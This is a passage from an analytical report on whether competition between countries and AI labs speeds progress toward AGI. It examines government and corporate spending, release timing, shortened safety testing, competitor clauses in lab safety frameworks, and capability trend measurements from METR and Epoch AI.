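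European and Gulf investment has less to do with reaching AGI first. The EU announced its €200 billion plan largely to avoid dependence on foreign technology, and set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want an industry that can replace income from oil. Abu Dhabi is building a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, but OpenAI and other American companies will use much of the first part. Gulf money may speed up AGI more than a national research programme would if it lets an American lab build a data centre it couldn't otherwise afford, but it won't speed up AGI if it only moves a planned data centre from Texas to Abu Dhabi.

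Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with $39 billion in grants for chip manufacturing, largely because it feared dependence on Asia and competition from China. Rivalry clearly increased the budget, but some of the new American factories will make chips that Taiwan would otherwise have made, and those chips would have reached AI labs anyway.

### Military AI

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, argued that states were not in an AI arms race, even in defence spending, where we would most expect to see one. In political science, an arms race involves rivals increasing their military spending or forces at an abnormal rate. One outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at about $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, less than 1% of its budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre did worry that competition would make armed forces less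 cautious and lead them to deploy systems they hadn't tested properly, but this is not a claim about speed.

One reply is that the figure depends heavily on what counts as AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in the 2024 fiscal year, or 0.2% of its total request. Its 2026 request gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, or 1.4% of the total. The 2027 request included more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, out of a defence budget of about $1.5 trillion. If Congress funded the full request, the share would be over 3%, and the growth would look much more like an arms race in Scharre's sense.

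However, most of that money would buy aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. A drone that can navigate without a satellite signal doesn't need to reason about unfamiliar problems, so buying thousands of them adds little to AGI research. A rapid build-up of autonomous weapons could therefore happen without making AGI arrive sooner, and might even compete with AGI research for engineers.

Another reply to Scharre is that a small budget can hide a strong military interest, because armed forces can buy what companies have already developed. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $800 million would be a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget and would cover little of the cost of the models. This supports the idea that the military is involved in frontier AI, but suggests that military demand isn't the main source of funding.

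Chinese military spending on AI is harder to measure. CSET researchers examined thousands of Chinese procurement records and estimated in 2021 that the People's Liberation Army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems, or about 0.8% of the official defence budget. Scharre gave a similar share for the United States. Including secret contracts would raise both countries' figures.

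### Whether China is racing for AGI

Some analysts think the United States and China have different goals for AI. On this view, Americans are trying to build the most capable AI first, while the Chinese government wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI widely. Being early is an advantage in pursuing the first goal, but the second is closer to electrification, where a country can do well with technology invented elsewhere.

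Official documents give this view considerable support. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, and the White House called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, instead sets adoption targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of a race narrative, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach AGI or superintelligence first.

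LineShine fits this account too. A government that cared above all about training the largest AI model would be unlikely to showcase a machine without AI accelerators. But export controls limited China's choices, and it could be putting its best AI chips into undisclosed data centres.

Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's primary objective in February 2025. If these companies are close behind American labs, the labs have rivals whether or not the Chinese government has a plan for AGI. The Politburo did call in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation makes the statement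 sound much more like an entry into a race.

A lack of announcements is also weak evidence about intentions. For years the TOP500 listed no new flagship machine from China, although Chinese laboratories were running some of the fastest computers in the world. An AGI programme would be harder to hide than a supercomputer because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips and many well-known researchers, but outsiders could miss its early stages.

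The contrast with the United States is also less sharp than the slogans suggest. The American strategy has long passages on adoption, exports and building permits, and the US government has not funded an AGI project on a scale close to that of the Manhattan Project. American companies are pursuing AGI mostly with private money. In both countries, the clearest evidence of a race for AGI comes from companies, and government policy affects the race mainly through the chips, electricity and contracts those companies can get.

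Beijing's focus on adoption could still speed up AGI, even if nobody there is trying to reach it first. If Chinese factories and offices pay for AI, the companies that supply it will have more revenue to spend on research, and data centres that serve those customers can also train new models. But much of that investment would make commercial sense without an American rival, so attributing the resulting progress to a race would overstate the effect of rivalry.

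## Company spending, release dates and testing time

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that four American companies spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the money went on AI data centres. The quarter's total was over a hundred times what American civilian agencies spent on AI research in all of 2023.

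| Company | Spending, July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

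The planned total for 2026 is more than 2% of American GDP, over five times the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effort on AI, because the companies build in many countries and some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. All four companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars.

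The best-known plan is Stargate, which President Trump announced in January 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Spread evenly, that is $125 billion a year, less than Google plans to spend in 2026. Adding Stargate to other companies' budgets risks counting a data centre twice, once when OpenAI promises to rent it and again when a partner pays for it.

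Nvidia supplies most of the chips, so its sales provide a check on these figures. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its revenue a year earlier was $57.0 billion. The company expects about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But that quarter has an extra week, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes, so weekly revenue would grow by only about 4%.

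Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud and internet companies came to $60.1 billion. The growth rates Nvidia gave for its other sales imply that this figure rose by about 71% in a year, roughly as fast as the four companies' spending. Data-centre sales to everyone else nearly tripled, so the boom has spread well beyond the companies in the table.

### Rivals or customers

Executives sometimes explain this spending in terms that suggest a race. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of under-investing in AI was much greater than the risk of over-investing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the higher risk. A company without competitors might say the same if it expected to turn customers away for lack of capacity. Pichai also pointed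 out that Google could use any spare capacity for its other products, which makes overbuilding less costly.

Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." A company with more demand than it can meet would want more data centres even if it had no competitors.

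However, some of the demand comes from the race between AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. Microsoft can truthfully call that customer demand, even if OpenAI wants the chips because it fears losing to Google. Cloud revenue therefore can't show whether spending is driven by customer demand or by competition unless the cloud companies also publish how much of it comes from rival AI labs.

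The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. This shows that the companies are betting on future revenue, but a monopolist that expected a huge market might do the same. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity required faster investment. He didn't say whether the urgency came from customers or competitors.

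Meta is the most likely of the four to be spending because of rivals, since it earns most of its money from advertising and has less reason to build data centres for other companies. It told investors that Muse, its AI system, is very expensive to run and will become profitable only once it costs less and brings in enough revenue. But Meta also uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, which would be worth paying for even without rivals.

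Better evidence would come from situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour:

| What happens | If customers drive the spending | If rivals drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Many chips sit idle | Companies cut their orders | Companies keep building while rivals do |
| A rival cuts its plans, but customers don't | Others spend as much as before, or more to win its customers | Others ease off |
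| A rival announces a breakthrough, but customers order nothing new | Plans stay the same | Plans grow |
| New chips arrive | Most of them run models for customers | Most of them train and test new models |

Nobody can observe how the companies would respond to idle chips while customers are still waiting for capacity, but there is some evidence on how labs use their chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and about $2 billion on running its models for users. That split seems to fit a company racing its rivals better than one struggling to serve its customers. But a new business with no rivals might also put most of its compute into improving its product, and the split may have changed as the number of users has grown.

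### How much sooner the chips arrive

Even where rivalry raises spending, the extra money may not buy many more chips at first. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, though it still had customers waiting. When suppliers can't produce any faster, buyers competing for the same chips mainly push up the price. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so only about a quarter of its revenue went on the direct cost of what it sold. Over several years, profits like these encourage suppliers to expand, and Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion.

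A rough calculation shows how much rivalry might speed up the growth of computing power. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for new additions, and rivalry accounts for a constant quarter of that computing power. Without rivalry, the world would reach any given amount about 3.8 months later (12 × ln(4/3)/ln 2.5). If rivalry accounts for half, the delay is about nine months.

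The delay is longer if rivalry raises the growth rate of computing power. If computing power would only double each year without rivalry, after three years it would be 8 times its starting level instead of about 16 times. Reaching the higher level would take almost another year, and the delay would keep growing. We don't know which case is closer to the truth. A delay in computing power also wouldn't necessarily delay AGI by the same amount, because progress also depends on better algorithms.

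### Two code reds

Companies' reactions to rivals are easier to see in their release dates than in their budgets, but competition can lead a lab to release a product earlier without speeding up its discoveries.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it had finished training early that year, and OpenAI reportedly hurried the release partly because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Google already had a chatbot that it hadn't released to the public. It responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red", an internal emergency, because its managers feared for the search business.

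*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". The chatbot still had too many problems in 2022. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, just under four months after ChatGPT came out. If Pichai meant a few months after ChatGPT, Google launched at about the time it would have anyway. If he meant a few months after Bard's launch, ChatGPT's release brought the launch forward by those months. In both cases, Google had already developed the basic capability.

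Google also reacted by merging its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Pichai said this would speed up progress, and the combined group released the first Gemini model that December. This is a more plausible case of faster development, because the merger let Google put more chips and researchers behind a single model. But it also replaced two partly independent attempts with one, and no one can say when the separate groups would have built an equally good model.

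Three years after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI itself came under pressure. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red to improve ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released the GPT-5.2 model ten days later.

Accounts differ on whether Gemini 3 brought that release forward. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* cites sources close to OpenAI's plans, who said the company moved the release to the 9th from later in December. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees apparently wanted more time. OpenAI's executives denied that the code red had set the date. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here* reports that Max Schwarzer, who led the later stages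 of training, said they had discussed that specific week many months earlier. OpenAI has a reason to deny that it rushed the model, and the unnamed sources may have known only part of its plan.

The disagreement matters little for the pace of research, because GPT-5.2 existed before the code red. OpenAI said that outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, and Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that the model was therefore finished before Altman's memo. Its training data ended on 31 August, eleven weeks before Gemini 3 came out. Even if TechRadar's sources were right that OpenAI had originally planned to release the model on New Year's Eve, it came out only 20 days early.

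The code red may also have slowed some work. OpenAI reportedly gave lower priority to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, so that it could make ChatGPT faster and more reliable. Agents are arguably more important for AGI than a better chatbot. The code red was also expected to be short. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Gemini 3 did less damage than Altman had feared and that OpenAI planned to end the code red in January 2026.

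### Launches that coincide by chance

Labs now release models so often that many launches will fall within a few days of each other by chance, so close release dates alone don't show that one lab was responding to another.

If two rivals each release a model about every 60 days, at random and independently of each other, together they average one release every 30 days. The 14-day window from seven days before a given date to seven days after it then contains an average of 14/30 ≈ 0.47 releases. The chance of no release in that window is e^−0.47, or about 63%, so the chance of at least one is about 37%.

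With four such rivals, the chance is about 61%. With two rivals that each launch exactly every 60 days, it is 41%. So if a lab has two rivals and launches twelve models a year, it should expect four or five of those launches to fall within a week of a rival's, even if all three labs ignore each other.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 23 days after Gemini 3. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released a new numbered model every 52 days on average. At that rate, the chance of a release in the 23 days after any given date is about 36%. GPT-5.2 also came only 29 days after GPT-5.1, but gaps that short can occur in a normal schedule, as when GPT-5.4 came 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, a version for programmers. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told Axios, in *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), that the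 company works on several versions at once, so two releases a month apart don't mean that it developed the second one in a month.

Sometimes the dates alone show that one event was not a reaction to another. Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion, on 21 January 2025, the day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 alarmed American investors, but Stargate could not have been a response to it because nobody could have arranged such a plan overnight.

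A fair test would count many launches. If 20 launches each had a 37% chance of falling close to a rival's launch, luck would produce seven or eight matches on average and twelve or more only about 3% of the time. Twelve matches would suggest a cause other than luck, but that cause might not be rivalry, because labs also plan around the same conferences and holidays and get new chips at about the same time. Competition may also delay a release, if a lab holds a finished model until a rival launches in order to overshadow it.

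### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing a new model called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

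OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This explanation has some merit. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A small improvement to a familiar model needs less testing than GPT-4 did, so testing would probably have become shorter even without rivals.

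Automation doesn't explain everything in the report. The sources also complained of fewer resources and less thorough tests, and said that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older, weaker models. With GPT-4, testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A test that lasts a few days could miss such problems. The article also cites a report that in 2024 OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests, which suggests the company set the launch date first and fitted the testing around it.

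Even if rivalry caused the whole cut in testing time, the cut would bring releases forward only once, and by a limited amount. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every ten weeks and reduces testing from 26 weeks to one. Customers get the next model 25 weeks earlier than they would have. After that, new models still arrive every ten weeks, because the lab is not building them any faster. The lab can't repeat the saving, because only one week of testing is left.

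An earlier release can speed up later research indirectly. It brings in revenue sooner, shows the lab how people use the model, and gives competitors something to study. ChatGPT had the largest effect of this kind. OpenAI built it on a model whose training had ended months before, and its popularity helped start the investment boom that now pays for much larger models. Most releases influence investors much less, so cutting a week from testing doesn't necessarily bring AGI a week closer.

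### Permission to match a rival

Some labs' safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. If another developer releases a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements for that type of capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

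OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had already begun to rewrite the framework, so the clause may change. Other labs have had similar provisions. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

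These clauses are evidence that the labs expect pressure from competitors, but they save time only if a lab uses them. OpenAI's third condition also limits how far safeguards can fall. If several labs adopted the same rule and kept to it, each could lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful lab, but not below them. One reckless company could therefore lead all the others to weaken their safeguards, even if it had little chance of reaching AGI first.

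Whether weakening safeguards would speed up development depends on when the safeguards apply. OpenAI requires safeguards for models at its "High" level to be in place before release, so relaxing them would mainly bring the release forward. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its development.

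The saving at that level could be modest. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If this applied to all of the company's research, OpenAI could do about 20% more research computing with the same chips by dropping the monitoring completely. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, research would go about 10% faster, and a year's work would take about eleven months. Under the competitor clause, OpenAI could save that much only if its rival did almost no monitoring.

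## Measured AI progress and its possible causes

A company can move a release date without getting better at building AI, so we need to measure what models can do to find out whether research has sped up. Two widely used measures show faster progress since 2024, but neither shows what caused it.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

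P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

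The best model tested in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. The published version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimates that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

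A simple check gives a similar answer. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Starting from 50 minutes instead gives a doubling time of 4.0 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, 4.75 doublings would have taken 33 months, so on this measure AI is about 13 months ahead of its earlier trend.

The check uses only two readings, and METR changed the tasks between them. The old set had so few long tasks that METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. The new set adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The change of tasks could account for some of the rise to 27 hours.

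Single estimates of a model's time horizon are also very noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November was close to her January prediction.

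The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

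Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At the old doubling rate, models would have passed through the easier range between about mid-2022 and late 2024. If so, progress has sped up since then by more than the doubling times suggest.

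A bigger doubt is whether these gains carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is a kind of work AGI would need to do, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

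### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years, because the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on this index rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by about 14 a year since. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

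Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June, had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new record is therefore about five months ahead of the trend, but still within that interval, at its upper limit. The rise from the June record of 162.5 is equivalent to about 28 points a year, twice the trend rate. Two records are too few to establish a new trend, especially when the June score has a margin of error of about three points either way.

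METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more evidence of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. Investigators spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's yearly gain on a similar index rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025. METR's central estimate is that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

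The size of that increase depends on how one interprets a small number of scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, but *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

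Some of Anthropic's gain also came from catching up. In September 2025 its best public model on Epoch's index, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. By June 2026 Anthropic held the record, and its best score had risen 15.6 points while the record had risen 12.5.

### What the gains come from

AI improves because labs use more compute, because they find better algorithms, and increasingly because AI does some of the research. The usual estimates for the first two date from 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Multiplying 4.5 by 2.8 gives nearly 13-fold growth a year in "effective compute", with about 60% coming from compute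 and 40% from algorithms on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning models have since changed how labs train and use AI, so this split is only a rough guide to the present.

METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It concluded that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

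In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of that acceleration. He points out that researchers who get more done with AI also need more compute to test their ideas, so a lab has good reason to buy it for them. He uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. In this model, a lab would need 3.2 times as much labour to go 1.9 times as fast with the same compute, but only 1.9 times as much if it increased compute by the same factor.

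The disagreement changes the breakdown of Anthropic's 29 points a year:

| Source of the yearly gain | AI caused 80% of the acceleration | AI caused 50% of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 15 points | 15 points |
| AI doing research | 11 points | 7 points |
| Other new causes, including research compute | 3 points | 7 points |

If the older split between compute and algorithms still held, compute would account for about nine of the 15 points in the earlier pace and algorithms for six. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier rather than from more research effort. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that work.

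METR's guess is also relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may meet this threshold soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

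### How much of this needs rivals

Compute probably depends on rivalry more than the other two do, because a lab can decide to buy more of it as soon as it feels threatened. But customers help pay for it. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A single lab could collect much of that revenue, perhaps at higher prices, but it might spend less of it on chips if it didn't fear being overtaken. Based on the earlier calculation on company spending, if rivalry accounts for a constant quarter to half of the world's AI compute, its absence would delay reaching any given amount of compute by about four to nine months.

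A single lab could improve algorithms faster or slower than competing labs would, since it would avoid duplicated experiments but might try fewer approaches. The reasoning models of 2024 came from OpenAI, already a leading lab, so this advance didn't depend on a newcomer with a different idea. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have developed them as soon without Google and Anthropic close behind.

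Any lab whose models can write code and run experiments would want to use them in its own research, with or without competitors. A lone lab might do so more cautiously and might give more of its chips to paying customers. Still, if METR is right about the 80%, the largest new cause of Anthropic's acceleration would also exist at a lone lab once its models were good enough.

This also affects how much time rivalry can save from now on. If AI begins to speed up research greatly at some level of capability, and rivalry brings that level forward by six months, everything that follows also comes six months sooner, but no more than that unless rivalry keeps adding to the pace. Extra resources save less time when less work remains, as in a race that starts late. Caution could still make a big difference, because a lab without rivals might choose to spend years on a stage that it could finish in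 one. In Gan's model, three labs take 37 months longer over the final stage when speed can't win them the prize.

### Rivals or reasoning models

The clearest change in Epoch's trend came with reasoning models, after competition had already increased. ChatGPT alarmed Google in late 2022, Google merged its AI groups in April 2023, and Elon Musk founded xAI the same year. Yet the record score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

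That isn't strong evidence against rivalry as a cause, since new competitors need time to buy chips and train models. If the delay is one to two years, the rush that followed ChatGPT could have helped cause the faster progress after September 2024. But an analyst who picks the delay after seeing the data can attribute almost any change in pace to some earlier competitor.

Later shocks did not visibly change the trend either. DeepSeek's R1 scored three points below OpenAI's best model in January 2025, and a single straight line fits the records before and after it. Gemini 3 Pro, which led OpenAI to declare its code red, was about one point below the trend line for its release date. OpenAI's response, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1, compared with 155.0 on the line. Some closeness is expected because these models helped determine the line, but the next few models after the code red were not well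 above it, as they would have been after a burst of progress.

The record also passed between companies less often while progress was faster. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had almost equal shares of the ten successive records among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. However, a count of records is a poor measure of competitive pressure, because OpenAI's rivals were often close behind. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 156.2 and 155.0 respectively.

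With so few records, even a real effect of competition would be hard to see. Suppose a new rival raised the trend from 14 points a year to 16. After a year the record would be two points higher than it would have been otherwise, which is less than the margin of error on a typical recent score. Researchers could detect the difference with any confidence only after several years, and only if nothing else changed. But in the past two years labs have introduced reasoning models, bought far more compute and begun to use AI for much of their research. Comparing labs doesn't solve the problem, because they all face roughly the same rivals.

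### Forecasts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This roughly means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would more than meet this report's definition of AGI.

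Their main reason was METR's work at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
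|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement continues | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them keep growing | Mid-2028 |

Much of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, the full model's date would move back. The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind several times in a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from the previous year. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75%. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's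 median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

All four methods project trends that already include whatever rivalry has contributed, and none estimates what those trends would be with fewer competitors, so an early forecast isn't evidence that rivalry caused the early date. The November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it describes what happens if labs keep going, whatever their reasons. The group's estimate of what a pause by a single lab would achieve is more relevant to the effect of rivalry, because in that scenario one competitor changes its behaviour and the others can respond.

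A large survey of AI researchers also came close to measuring the effect of rivalry. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the future of AI, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. They also asked how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much funding, or half as much research effort. The answers could help to estimate the effect of rivalry, but only together with an estimate of how much of the funding and effort would have disappeared if the labs had had no competitors, which the survey didn't cover.

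## Secrecy, open publication and the pace of progress

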